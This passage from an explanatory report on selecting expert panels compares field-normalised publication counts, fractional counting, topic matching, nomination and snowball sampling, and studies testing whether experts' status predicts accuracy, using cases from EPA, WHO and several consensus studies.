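AI writing tools may be widening the differences in publication counts between fields. Cunningham and colleagues counted words that AI systems use much more often than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in the abstracts of papers. Between 2020 and 2024 the frequency of these words more than tripled in computer science and engineering and rose by 50 to 60 per cent in history, philosophy and sociology. The researchers took their word list from science and engineering abstracts, so it may miss AI use in the humanities. An organiser cannot use these figures to correct publication counts, because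 they measure word use and not papers per person. The study also gives no basis for correcting for paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of papers. Cunningham and colleagues mention them as one possible reason for longer author lists but do not estimate how common they are in each field.

### Dividing by the field's average

The usual correction is field normalisation, which gives a person a score of c / m, where c is their count and m is the field's average. A score of 2 means twice the average. The formula works for both publications and citations.

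Radicchi and colleagues made the best-known case for adjusting counts by field, using citations to single articles in 14 fields. Articles with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. After they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions were almost identical. By this measure, an aerospace article with 20 citations (20 / 5.65 = 3.5) did better than a developmental biology article with 100 (100 / 38.67 = 2.6).

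They also pooled the fields and ranked all the articles together. In a fair ranking, about 20 per cent of each field's articles should be in the top 20 per cent. The standard deviation of this share across fields was 12.4 percentage points with raw citations and 1.15 points with normalised citations, close to the 1.09 expected by chance. They concluded that every field has the same citation distribution apart from its average, and called this universality.

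*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the test on 184 fields, including the social sciences. If universality held, about 10 per cent of each field's articles would be in the overall top 10 per cent. The share was below 9 or above 11 per cent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It was 7 per cent in crystallography and 14 per cent in the materials science of paper and wood. Fields with a high share were mostly in engineering, materials science and the social sciences, where the average article gets few citations. Articles from 1994 showed a similar pattern, so the differences were not just noise.

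Part of the disagreement came from articles that nobody had cited, which Radicchi and colleagues left out. About two-thirds of aerospace articles were uncited. Including them lowers the field's average from 5.65 citations to 1.99 and raises the score of an aerospace article with 20 citations from 3.5 to 10. When Waltman and colleagues also left out the uncited articles, only 23 of 176 fields deviated, against 14 expected by chance. The deviations grew much larger when they shortened the window from ten years to three, which is a problem for panels because organisers usually want people with recent work.

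Both teams still favour normalisation. Waltman and colleagues argue that some fields may really have a few very influential papers and many minor ones, so a correction that forced all fields into the same shape would hide a real difference. Radicchi and Castellano later proposed dividing citations by one field-specific number and raising the result to the power of another. According to *Science of science* (2022), the distributions then match across nearly all fields. Even the simpler normalisation removes most of the distortion. Crystallography and the paper-and-wood field differ by a factor of two after normalisation, while raw counts can differ by a factor of 50.

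Organisers rank people, however, so they have to combine the scores of each person's papers. Waltman gives an example of five papers with 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations, where comparable papers average 21, 4, 2, 5 and 2. Dividing each paper's citations by its own average and then averaging the five scores gives 1.07, slightly above average. Dividing the total of 30 citations by the total of the averages, 34, gives 0.88, slightly below. Most specialists now seem to prefer the first method, but the question is not settled. Waltman also points out that a sum of normalised citations still grows with the number of papers, so people in fields that publish a lot keep an advantage.

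Radicchi and colleagues corrected the h-index for differences between fields in both citations and publication rates. They sort a person's papers by normalised citations, then divide each paper's rank by the average number of papers that people in the field publish in a year. The index is the last adjusted rank that is smaller than the paper's normalised citation score. In their example, a person has six papers with scores of 4.1, 2.8, 2.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, in a field where people publish an average of two papers a year. The third paper's adjusted rank is 3 / 2 = 1.5, which is below its score of 2.2. The fourth's is 2.0, which is above its score of 1.6, so the index is 1.5.

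There is some support for normalising publication counts. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas studied 30 fields and found much the same lopsided pattern in all of them, with many people publishing little and a few publishing a lot. Someone with twice the average number of articles should therefore have roughly the same standing in any field. But the average depends on whom the organisers count. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found an average of about 2.8 articles per person over nine years because they included everyone who had published even once, such as students who wrote one paper and left. Leibel counted only people who had been active for ten years, which gives a higher average and therefore lower normalised scores.

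Some analysts also correct for how much publication counts vary within a field. *Gender shapes the relationship between productivity and journal prestige in science* (2026) subtracts the discipline's average for that year from a person's count and divides by the standard deviation. This can change the order of two candidates who are both well above average, as the ranking example below shows.

### Dividing papers among their authors

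Fractional counting splits each paper among its authors, so each of five authors gets 0.2 of a paper. This removes the advantage of large teams but changes how fields rank. Piro, Aksnes and Rørstad (2013), in *A macro analysis of productivity differences across fields*, looked at everything researchers at Norwegian universities published over four years. Medicine, natural science and technology were the most productive fields when every author got credit for a whole paper, but the humanities and social sciences were the most productive under fractional counting. An organiser's choice of counting method therefore affects which fields will fill the panel.

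Equal shares are crude, because authors rarely do equal work. Other schemes give more credit to the first author, who has usually done the most. For a paper with five authors, the schemes that Waltman compares give the first author between 33 and 62 per cent. Leibel adapted a scheme in which the first of five authors gets about 46 per cent, and gave the second-largest share to the last author, who is often the head of the group. These schemes don't work where authors are listed alphabetically, as is common in mathematics, economics and high-energy physics, because they would give the most credit to whoever comes first in the alphabet.

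Fractional counts may not be what a panel organiser should want. Waltman mentions the argument that whole counts measure participation and fractional counts measure contribution. Someone who worked on 30 clinical trials with nine colleagues each gets credit for only three papers under fractional counting, but may know what went wrong in all 30. That knowledge could improve a forecast about future trials. For a question that depends on one difficult theory, someone who wrote three papers alone may be the better choice.

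### An invented ranking

The three candidates in this example are invented. They work in different fields and compete for places on the same panel.

| Candidate | Papers (c) | Field's average (m) | Score (c / m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 1.11 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |

By raw count the order is A, B, C. Normalisation reverses it, because A is barely above average in a field where people publish a lot, while C has more than twice as many papers as a typical colleague. Correcting for spread as well could change the order again. If the standard deviations were 10 in A's field, 4 in B's and 5 in C's, the scores would be 0.2, 1.5 and 1.0 respectively, and B would come first.

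Suppose C works on the border between two fields, and the organisers put C in B's field instead. C's score falls to 9 / 8 = 1.13, almost level with A and well behind B, although C's papers and the formula have not changed. Anyone who wanted a particular candidate on the panel could greatly improve that candidate's chances by arguing about which field the candidate belongs to.

Borderline cases are common. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas report that only 30.8 per cent of their 17.2 million author records belong to people with all their work in one field. They say this exaggerates the spread, since 29 per cent of the articles were in journals that Web of Science places in two or more fields. The figure also counts someone active in three fields three times. Of the 9.6 million different people in the data, about 55 per cent have all their work in one field, which still leaves a large minority whom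 an organiser could put in more than one.

There is also no single right size for a field. Web of Science has about 250 subject categories, but an analyst can also use 60 broad fields, or 22. Waltman describes studies in which normalised scores changed with the level of detail, and one in which the results for university departments stayed much the same. Medical categories are especially difficult because citation habits differ strongly within a single category. In an interdisciplinary subject such as co-simulation, the ranking therefore depends on how the organisers assign people to fields, which they have to decide without a formula.

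### Separate lists and matching

Organisers can avoid the formula by ranking people only against others in their own field and giving each field a fixed number of places. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) also ranks within fields, defining top performers as the most productive 10 per cent of authors in each discipline and period. Okoli and Pawlowski similarly use separate lists for academics, officials and practitioners. In the invented example, A, B and C would each head their own list, and a panel with one place per field would include all three.

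The organisers then have to decide how many places each field gets. Equal numbers treat every field as equally useful for the question, and numbers in proportion to size let the biggest field dominate. Publication data can't settle this, so the quotas should follow from what expertise the problem requires, which Häder advises working out before looking for names. How candidates are assigned to fields matters as much as before. If the organisers list C in B's field, which has only one place, B gets it with 14 papers and C is left out.

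Ranking within a field doesn't make everyone in it comparable either. PRIO's *Do Men Really Publish More than Women?* describes Norwegian data in which most of the gap in output between men and women disappeared when researchers compared people in the same field and kind of post. The publication counts of a professor and a postdoctoral researcher in one field can be as hard to compare as those of two people in different fields.

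Matching compares the subjects people have published on with the subject of the panel, rather than counting their publications. Rahman (2018), in *Determining cognitive distance between publication portfolios of evaluators and evaluees*, developed six ways of doing this for panels that evaluate university research groups. In one, the analyst plots each person's papers on a map of 10,675 journals, where journals that cite each other heavily lie close together. The analyst then measures the distance between the centre of a panelist's papers and the centre of the research group's. A short distance suggests that the panelist knows the group's subject.

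Rahman checked which method picked out the panelist the organisers had chosen as each group's main assessor. The map method did best. All the methods singled out one person better when they used journals rather than Web of Science's broader subject categories. Small differences in distance meant little, so Rahman calculated a margin of error for each one.

To match forecasters to a question, organisers would need a set of papers to represent it, because there is no research group to compare people with. Choosing that set leaves as much room for error as choosing search terms. Matching also favours people whose papers are close to the existing literature, but a question about why wells fail might need someone whose papers are about pumps. Rahman's benchmark was the organisers' own earlier choice, so a good result means that the method agrees with organisers, not that the chosen assessors judged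 well. A candidate with two closely related papers can also match better than one with 30 papers and much more experience, so organisers would still want some measure of depth.

### Practitioners have no comparable count

All of these corrections require publications. For an engineer at a water company who has written one paper, c / m has no sensible value. If the organisers compare the engineer with hydrologists who average eight papers, the score is 0.13, near the bottom. If they compare the engineer with other water company engineers, who might average 0.05 papers, the score is 20, far above every academic on the list. Neither score measures what the engineer knows about wells. Fractional counting and matching don't help someone with no papers, which is one reason organisers turn to nomination.

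Some organisers try to score publications and professional experience on one scale. For *Health and safety management actions*, Herrera-Pérez, Pardo-Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gathered ten occupational physicians to discuss how small and medium-sized companies could reduce accidents linked to medication. They gave candidates 1 point for each year of professional experience and 2 points for each medical journal article, book or book chapter, so one article counted as much as two years of work. A doctorate earned 4 points.

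Two physicians on the panel each had 30 years of experience. The one with 18 articles had the highest score, 80, and the one with no articles had the lowest, 36. The 18 articles added as many points as 36 years in practice would have.

The panelists' ranking depends on this exchange rate between articles and years of experience. One panelist had 24 years of experience and 12 articles and scored 60, ahead of another with 40 years and 3 articles, who scored 54. At one point per article instead of two, the first would have scored 48 and the second 51. The article does not explain why a publication should be worth two years of experience. It cites earlier work for the scoring system, but a rate chosen for a different panel is not necessarily right for this one.

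The organisers contacted the medical services of seven organisations that handle workplace health for companies, and 19 doctors volunteered. Anyone who met at least four of the listed criteria was eligible, whatever their points total. Thirteen qualified, and 10 of them took part. The panelist with no articles seems to have been an exception, because the published scores show points for this person under only three criteria: a medical degree, years of experience and work as an occupational physician. If the organisers had applied their rule strictly, they would have excluded a doctor with 30 years in practice who needed only one article to qualify.

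## How nomination works and whom it adds

A doctor with 30 years in practice and no articles does not appear in a citation database, but other doctors know of them and can nominate them. Organisers who ask for nominations miss anyone the nominators have not heard of.

### Who names whom

When organisers say they used nomination to bring in practitioners, they may mean that practitioners named the candidates, that other people named practitioners, or that the organisers added practitioners they already knew. Reports often don't distinguish between these procedures, although they lead to different panels.

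Practitioners who name candidates may well choose academics. If an organiser asks the engineers at a water company who understands failing wells, they may name the professor who wrote their handbook. The engineers' experience has then influenced who joins the panel, but the panel still has no members who repair wells.

If academics nominate practitioners, the panel gains people who work in the field, but they tend to be the ones academics meet, such as engineers who speak at conferences, sit on advisory committees or supply data for research. A professor is less likely to think of an engineer who spends every week at drilling sites in a remote district.

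Organisers who add people they know aren't strictly using nomination, because nobody outside the team has recommended those people. The co-simulation team found some of its industry experts this way, and *Core principles of evolutionary medicine* took more than half of its names from its own organisers. If the same organisers also decide whom to ask for nominations, their network affects both the names they add and the nominations they receive.

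Readers can tell these procedures apart only if the organisers report who nominated each panelist and the occupations of both nominator and panelist. Okoli and Pawlowski advise noting who suggested whom, which covers the nominations but not the occupations.

### Snowball sampling and co-nomination

Organisers who use snowball sampling keep asking for names for a fixed number of rounds or until few new ones appear. Suppose five starting people each name four others, and half of the names are new in every round. The first round adds 10 people, the second 20 and the third 40, for a total of 75 with the original five. In a small field the share of new names soon falls. Organisers often take this as a sign that the list is nearly complete, but it may be complete only for the part of the field that the starting people know. If hydrologists and well engineers never mention each other, a snowball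 that starts among hydrologists will not reach the engineers, however many rounds it runs.

In the strict statistical version of snowball sampling, the starting people are drawn at random from the population and each names a fixed number of others. Panel organisers can seldom make such a draw. *Towards representative expert surveys* (Christopoulos, 2009) defends a version called peer esteem snowballing on different grounds. Researchers who interview a few experts struggle to show that their sample is representative, so Christopoulos borrows methods that network researchers developed for hidden populations. If a subject has few experts, a snowball can reach a sizeable share of them, and how the starting people were chosen then matters less. Christopoulos accepts that nobody can attach a robust measure of reliability to the result. The argument also requires some idea of how many experts there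 are.

Co-nomination is a form of snowball sampling that also records which people the same respondent names. Organisers link every two people on a respondent's list, so a list of five people produces ten pairs. A pair that appears on several lists is less likely to be a coincidence. The organisers can draw the field as a network and look for clusters, which a tally of nominations would not show. Nedeva, Georghiou and colleagues applied the method to the national programme behind the 1995 British technology forecast (*The use of co-nomination to identify expert participants for Technology Foresight*, 1996).

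Giusti and Georghiou tried co-nomination in 1988 on Britain's national information technology programme, which paid for joint research by companies and universities. They asked researchers to name others whose work was similar or relevant to their own, then compared the resulting network with citation scores. Some researchers in industry and government had low citation scores but central places in the network. This is fairly direct evidence that nomination can find people whom a citation ranking would leave out, at least in a field where employers restrict publication or do not care about it.

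*Mapping research fields using co-nomination* (Karaulova, Nedeva and Thomas, 2020) applies the method to heavy flavour physics, where publication counts are almost useless. Heavy flavour physicists study particles that contain certain heavy quarks, and many of them work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Their papers may list thousands of authors in alphabetical order, and a member of a large collaboration can appear on several papers a week, so it is hard to tell from publication counts who had the ideas.

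The team took 516 starting names from the participant lists of three regular workshops. It asked each physicist to name up to five people who currently influenced them intellectually, then wrote to everyone newly named. It stopped after five rounds, when the share of new names had fallen to about 30 per cent. Of the 1,479 people invited, 291 (20 per cent) answered. They made 1,063 nominations on the question about influence, naming 671 different people an average of 1.6 times each. The process took six months, far longer than a database search.

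The physicist with the most nominations, 19, was a theorist whose work was not very highly cited. Several other leading nominees held senior positions in one CERN experiment. The team also mapped citations from 2,310 articles. Most of the highest-ranking "authors" on that map were whole collaborations, and the top individual was best known for simulation software. The map was better at showing the older work on which the field rests, but the nominations better identified who mattered at the time. An organiser seeking forecasts about the next ten years would probably prefer the nominations.

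Two physicists looked at the nomination network and judged it valid, although they thought it neglected researchers outside Europe and that one fashionable research topic dominated it. Their approval is weak evidence because one of them had advised the team at the start and recommended the other, and both appeared in the network.

### Published authors as nominators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined a publication ranking with nomination when it asked experts how strongly fine particles in the air affect death rates. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the monetary benefits in its assessments of the Clean Air Act, so an error in this relationship could change the whole calculation. In an earlier pilot, in 2003 and 2004, EPA had used peer nomination to pick five experts from a narrow starting list, the members of two National Research Council committees. Its scientific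 advisers criticised the panel as too small.

For the full study, the agency hired the consulting firm Industrial Economics, which explains how it selected experts in EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006). The consultants searched Web of Science for papers published between 1945 and 2005 on air pollution and death or illness. They ranked people by the number of these papers on which they were first, second or last author. They used the ranking to choose nominators instead of panelists, and wrote to the top 32 people.

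The consultants divided the 32 at random into four groups of eight and asked everyone for ten names. All the groups received the same general criteria, including a request for a balanced set of scientific opinions, but each also had its own brief:

- people who knew most about long-term exposure, or about the weaknesses of the existing long-term studies
- people who had contributed most on biological mechanisms, or on whether particles really cause the deaths
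- people with experience of expert committees, review articles or risk assessment for policy
- people doing innovative research on particles and mortality, or who had contributed most to understanding the health effects of particles

Of the 32 asked for nominations, 25 sent names. The consultants chose nine people: the two whom each group nominated most often, then the remaining person with the most nominations. This kept someone popular with one group from displacing a specialist whom another group preferred. If a person declined, the next on that group's list took the place, provided that at least half of the group's respondents had named them.

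Eight of the final 12 panelists had been among the 32 nominators. Nobody could nominate themselves, so other people had named all eight. The nomination stage filled nine places but seems to have added only one person who was not already near the top of the publication ranking. EPA considered the overlap reasonable, because the ranking had identified frequently published researchers. The consultants had also sent the nominators an alphabetical list of authors from the literature search as a prompt. Nominators could name people who were not on the list, but it probably brought published authors to mind.

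Most of the nine were epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, although the organisers had hoped for more variety. The search terms probably contributed to this. A paper had to contain at least one of "epidemiology", "human", "time-series", "cohort" or "clinical", so toxicologists who experiment on animals would have had fewer matching papers. Asking one group for experts on biological mechanisms did not correct the imbalance, because its members came from the same ranking.

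EPA then asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation that specialises in air pollution, to nominate experts in biology, medicine and toxicology. The institute supplied ten unranked names and two alternates, and the consultants contacted them in random order. Five declined and three accepted. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one expert in medicine.

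The panelists based their estimates mainly on two long-term studies of American populations. The panel included Douglas Dockery and C. Arden Pope, who had led the papers from those studies that EPA already used in its calculations. The people who know a study best are often its authors, so panels chosen by publication rankings or colleagues' recommendations will often include people who have to judge their own evidence.

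### Field workers and food safety

To estimate how much illness comes from food, the World Health Organization (WHO) began its search for experts with professional networks rather than a publication ranking. Many of the microbes in contaminated food also spread through water, soil, animals or human contact, and most countries have no data on the share of cases from each route. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, asked experts to estimate these shares for 19 hazards (18 microbes and parasites, and lead) in 14 regions of the world.

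Each hazard had its own panel of between 6 and 15 people, and some experts served on several. Ten panels gave estimates for all 14 regions. On the other nine, experts chose the regions they knew, so someone with long experience in West Africa but none elsewhere could take part.

The starting names came from WHO's own advisory group on foodborne disease and from other networks. Those networks included laboratories that track foodborne infections, national food safety authorities, joint committees of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the scientific panels of the European Food Safety Authority, and WHO's regional advisers. The organisers asked these people to name others, and stopped once they had enough candidates for panels of about 8 to 12. They didn't try to find every expert, so their numbers don't show what share of the world's specialists they reached.

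The candidates sent a CV, a declaration of interests and a form about their experience, and indicated which panels they thought suited them. The heads of the task forces in WHO's advisory group, who were not eligible themselves, then chose the panel members, considering education, past and present posts, years of experience and the spread of regions within each panel.

Hald and colleagues acknowledge that many elicitations use publication records to identify experts. They chose not to rely on these records alone because that would have excluded public-health field workers and food-safety professionals in developing countries. This is a strong reason given their subject. People who investigate cholera outbreaks in a particular district, for example, may hold much of the knowledge about how the disease spreads there and have no incentive to write journal articles.

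| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Asked by email | 299 |
| Said they were interested | 154 |
| Sent the required documents | 103 |
| Enrolled | 100 |
| Completed the interview | 78 |
| Returned their estimates | 73 |
| Included in the results | 72 |

Three people who sent their documents did not qualify, one for lack of experience and two because of possible conflicts of interest. WHO paid nobody, and lack of time was the main reason people gave for dropping out after enrolling. This may have affected field workers more than university researchers, who can often count such work as part of their job. The organisers describe the final panels by hazard and region, not by occupation, so it is hard to tell how many field workers the nominations brought in.

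The organisers also checked the experts without relying on recommendations. In telephone interviews, without looking anything up, the experts answered 10 to 12 seed questions, such as how many confirmed cases of one common food infection the European Union would report for 2012. Each gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. The organisers gave more weight to experts whose ranges were reliable and narrow. The weighted panels passed the usual statistical test of accuracy for every hazard except lead, where they narrowly failed. This supports the nominated panels, but it doesn't show that panels chosen by publication counts would have done worse, because there were none to compare.

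For its next set of estimates, WHO switched to an open call for experts, published in July 2023, according to its *Nutrition and Food Safety*. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* reports that 146 experts made 1,463 assessments covering 29 hazards. An open call helps people whom nobody in the networks knows, but it also favours people who follow WHO's announcements and are confident enough to put themselves forward.

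### Separate standards for academics and practitioners

Some organisers judge academics by their publications and practitioners by their job responsibilities. For *The International Advanced Practice Nurse Integration Policy Intervention Taxonomy*, Porat‐Dahlerbruch, Miller and colleagues (2025) wanted a panel on how health systems can make better use of nurses with advanced training, such as those who prescribe medicines. Academics had to be still working in academia and have at least three research papers on the subject as first or senior author. Practice experts had to be responsible for bringing these nurses into the system, either as government policymakers or as managers at large care organisations.

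Three academics and two practice experts advised the team and nominated 74 people, giving their reasons. The team found that 57 met the criteria. It then looked up the lead researchers of 78 publications from a recent literature review, which added 12 eligible people whom the advisers had not named. Of these 69 candidates, 12 people from 10 countries took part. Seven were academics and five were practice experts.

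The check removed 17 of the 74 nominees, almost a quarter, even though the advisers had received the criteria. Without such a check, a nomination shows only that somebody thought of the person. The literature search produced about one in six of the eligible candidates. It would mostly have found academics, so finding practice experts probably depended on the contacts of five advisers. The team's definition also excluded most people a layperson would call practitioners. A nurse who had prescribed medicines for 20 years but had no management or government role did not qualify.

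For *Building a transdisciplinary expert consensus on the cognitive drivers of performance*, Albertella, Kirkham and colleagues (2023) set up four panels to rate how much mental abilities, such as attention, matter to people who perform under pressure. Three panels covered the military, competitive sport, and dangerous civilian work such as firefighting, and the fourth consisted of academics in relevant fields.

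A practitioner qualified through national or international recognition, for instance as a national team coach, or through suggestions from at least two experts. An academic needed three relevant papers as first or senior author. Practitioners who also did research could qualify with one key publication and two suggestions, so the two suggestions in effect replaced two papers. Like the points in the occupational physicians' study, this rule lets reputation substitute for publications at a fixed rate, but it only decides who is eligible and doesn't rank anyone.

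An advisory group of eight screened the names and set priorities. The organisers invited up to 20 people per panel because they wanted at least 10 to remain if half refused or dropped out. Sixty-eight people completed the first round, and 94 per cent of them stayed to the end. The ratings have no known right answer, so the study can't show whether people who qualified by recognition or suggestion judged better or worse than those who qualified by publications.

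### Do colleagues and citations pick the same people?

In *Expert judgments versus publication-based metrics*, Guba and Tsivinskaya (2022) compared the two methods across Russian sociology. They used a national citation index to identify 3,689 sociologists and surveyed all of them about influential scholars. The 818 who answered (22 per cent) mentioned 723 names. Guba and Tsivinskaya then tested how well publication and citation data predicted the number of mentions. The data predicted well who would be most influential and who would get no mentions, but did less well for people with a moderate number.

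An organiser who wants a dozen famous sociologists would therefore probably invite many of the same people under either method. For a panel of 80, the organiser has to go further down the list, where the methods disagree more. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because one more mention can noticeably change the rank of someone who has only two.

The agreement at the top does not make the two methods independent, because sociologists know who is widely cited and may name people for that reason. The survey also went only to people in a citation index, so it offers little evidence about practitioners who don't publish. Both methods measure reputation, which may not reflect accurate judgement.

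### Biases and their remedies

People tend to name others like themselves. In EPA's study, nominators drawn from a literature dominated by epidemiology chose mostly epidemiologists. Organisers can counter this by starting with a separate group for each kind of knowledge and reserving panel places for each. The groups have to differ in more than their instructions. EPA's four groups had different instructions but came from one ranking, and the panel became more varied only when the agency asked another organisation for names.

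People may also name friends, allies and former students. In *A Latin American, Portuguese and Spanish consensus on a core communication curriculum*, García de Leonardo, Ruiz-Moral and colleagues (2016) dealt with this by having candidates assess one another for a panel on how medical students should learn to talk to patients. Fifteen committee members began with their own contacts and asked each new person for more names, which produced 104 candidates. Each candidate could then class every person on the list as an unquestionable expert, a possible expert, or someone on whom they had no opinion. The organisers chose 51, paying most attention to people whom candidates from several institutions or countries had classed as experts, so a recommendation from one's own department was not enough. However, candidates had no "not an expert" option, so a person whom many colleagues thought unqualified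 would look much the same as one they did not know.

Well-connected people receive more nominations, regardless of their expertise. Suppose a field has 100 academics with 20 professional contacts each and 100 practitioners with 5 each. If respondents name contacts at random, the academics will receive about four times as many nominations as the practitioners.

Sociologists who study hidden populations can correct for the overrepresentation of well-connected people by asking people how many contacts they have and giving less weight to those with many. If a sample has 80 academics with 20 contacts each and 20 practitioners with 5 each, dividing each group's size by its contacts per person gives 80 / 20 = 4 and 20 / 5 = 4, which restores the groups' equal shares. Salganik and Heckathorn (2004) developed a method of this kind for groups such as drug users, the homeless and artists. They proved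 that under certain conditions its estimates become unbiased as the sample grows, whoever the starting people are. A panel of 12 is too small to benefit, and the method corrects estimates about a group but doesn't determine whom to invite. Panel organisers can more easily limit how many names each person gives, reserve places for practitioners, or ask each nominator for someone whom others are likely to overlook.

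The starting names also affect the result, though sometimes less than one would expect. One of the physics workshops had met in Mumbai, and Karaulova and colleagues thought that physicists from India were over-represented among their respondents. They found no such excess among the people the respondents named, probably in part because they used several rounds and 516 starting names. The nursing panel had only five advisers, who made one round of nominations, so one different adviser could have changed the list considerably. Organisers can reduce the effect by using several unrelated starting points, as WHO did, or by running more rounds. Publishing the starting list would let readers judge the effect for themselves.

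Some of these remedies conflict. Requiring two nominators to suggest the same person guards against one of them favouring a friend, but it makes it harder to include someone only one nominator knows, such as the engineer in the remote district. Organisers could make an exception for people whose work they can check in another way.

### How many experts did both lists miss?

Organisers who have both a database list and a nominated list can use the overlap to estimate how many experts they have not found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They might mark 60 fish, put them back, and later catch 40. If 15 of the 40 have marks, the 60 marked fish are probably about 37.5 per cent of the population, which gives an estimate of 60 / 0.375 = 160 fish.

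In an invented example, a database search finds 60 experts and nominators name 40, with 15 people on both lists. Multiplying the sizes of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 60 × 40 / 15 = 160 experts in total. The organisers have found 60 + 40 − 15 = 85 different people, a little over half of that total, and have missed about 75. Because the overlap is small, chance could easily change it by three. With 12 people on both lists the estimate would be 200, and with 18 it would be 133. An organiser who fails to notice that "J. Li" and "Jing Li" are the same person will count too little overlap and estimate too many experts.

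The calculation is reliable only if being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. Famous people break this condition because they publish a lot and nominators readily think of them. Suppose 10 of the 15 shared names are so famous that they were bound to be on both lists. Without them, the lists have 50 and 30 names and share 5, which suggests 50 × 30 / 5 = 300 less famous experts and 310 in total. The original estimate of 160 is then far too low, and the organisers have found about a quarter of the field instead of half.

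Practitioners who publish nothing can push the error in the other direction. Suppose 15 of the 40 nominees are such practitioners. They could not have been on the database list, so they reduce the overlap as a share of the nominated list and raise the estimate. Among people who publish, the estimate is 60 × 25 / 15 = 100, so the nominators named about one in four publishing experts. The overall estimate of 160 is right only if they also named one in four practitioners, which would mean the field has 60 practitioners. If the organisers had pressed the nominators for practitioners, and they named 15 out of only 20, the true total would be 120 and the estimate too high. If the nominators were academics who knew few practitioners, and named 15 out of 150, the true total would be 250 and the estimate too low.

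| What produced the same two lists | Experts in the field | Estimate of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Each list is independent of the other | about 160 | about right |
| Ten famous people were bound to be on both | about 310 | too low |
| Nominators found 15 of 20 practitioners who don't publish | about 120 | too high |
| Nominators found 15 of 150 practitioners who don't publish | about 250 | too low |

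Organisers can't tell from the two lists alone which case they are in. A third list, such as the replies to an open call, would let them check whether people on two of the lists were unusually likely to be on the third. Organisers can also avoid using one list to produce the other. In EPA's study, the nominators came from the top of the literature search and received a list of the authors it had found, so comparing nominations with the search results would have overstated the overlap and underestimated the number of experts.

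The nursing team kept its two sources more separate and could have made this calculation, but its article gives only the number of people the literature search added, which was 12, and not the number both methods found. If the search also found 12 of the 57 eligible nominees, it found 24 eligible people in all, and the estimated total is 57 × 24 / 12 = 114. If it found 30 of them, the estimated total is 57 × 42 / 30, or about 80, and the team's list of 69 candidates was nearly complete.

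## Tests of whether publications or reputation predict accuracy

Organisers who choose experts by publication count or by colleagues' nominations expect those experts to answer more accurately than the people they pass over. Researchers can test this by asking a group of experts questions with known answers and comparing the errors of those with high and low standing. Few have done so, and several of the tests cover a single subject or a small group.

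### Six workshops with factual questions

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested the common belief that experienced, well-qualified and highly regarded experts estimate facts better than other experts do. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people working in fields such as public health, quarantine and ecology. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years of experience, and had between 0 and 270 relevant publications.

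After brief introductions, the participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions, which the researchers had taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. The participants saw the group's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again in private.

To compare errors across questions with different units, Burgman and colleagues rescaled each question's answers and true value together, so that the lowest number became 0 and the highest became 1. If r is a person's rescaled answer and x is the rescaled truth, the error is |log₁₀((r + 1) / (x + 1))|. For example, if the truth is 40 and the answers run from 20 to 120, an answer of 60 gives r = 0.4 and x = 0.2, so the error is log₁₀(1.4 / 1.2) ≈ 0.067. A person's score is their average error over all questions,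 from 0 (perfect) to about 0.30 (the worst possible).

This scale is sensitive to wild guesses. If the highest answer were 1,020 instead of 120, the person who said 60 would have an error of only 0.008, and everyone except the wild guesser would look almost equally accurate.

The table shows how the ratings people received from their peers correlated with their number of publications and with their errors. In the last two columns, a negative number means that highly rated people were more accurate.

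| Workshop | People scored | Ratings and publications | Ratings and error, first answers | Ratings and error, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.35 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.59 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −0.12 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.50 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.29 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

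Peers' ratings had a statistically significant correlation with publications in only two of the six workshops. They correlated more closely with years of experience, with significant correlations in all six. People also rated themselves much as their peers did (correlations of 0.68 to 0.94), even where most participants had never met.

None of the 12 correlations between ratings and error was significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the most accurate people. But nine of the 12 were negative, meaning that higher-rated people tended to have smaller errors. With 20 people, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.44 to be significant, and the correlation for the risk analysts' final answers was just short of this, at −0.441. If the true correlation were −0.3, a workshop of 20 would fail to detect it about three times in four.

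The average of the six correlations for the final answers, weighted towards larger workshops, is about −0.18 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.36 to 0.01). The average for the first answers is almost the same, but they come from the same people, so it is not independent confirmation. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage or a modest one for higher-rated experts, but not with a strong one. At −0.18, ratings would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

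The article's summary calls publication record and years of experience unreliable predictors of accuracy, but its accuracy table tests only peers' ratings and does not give the correlation between publications and accuracy. Ratings were only loosely related to publications, so the table is weak evidence about publication counts. It is better evidence about nomination, because nominators, like raters, judge who is likely to know the answers.

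Discussion helped more than status did, and average errors fell after it in all six workshops. Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average was at least about as accurate as the highest-rated person's answers. But they appear to have compared the group's answers after discussion with the highest-rated person's answers before it, which favours the group.

### Weighting panelists by citations

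In 2008, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, tested citations more directly. They used seven panels from a European and American project on the consequences of nuclear accidents. The panels had between four and eight experts, whom the organisers had chosen partly for their publications. Cooke and colleagues combined each panel's answers in three ways:

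- Citation weights gave more influence to people whom other panelists cited in more papers. Self-citations, which usually outnumbered these, did not count.
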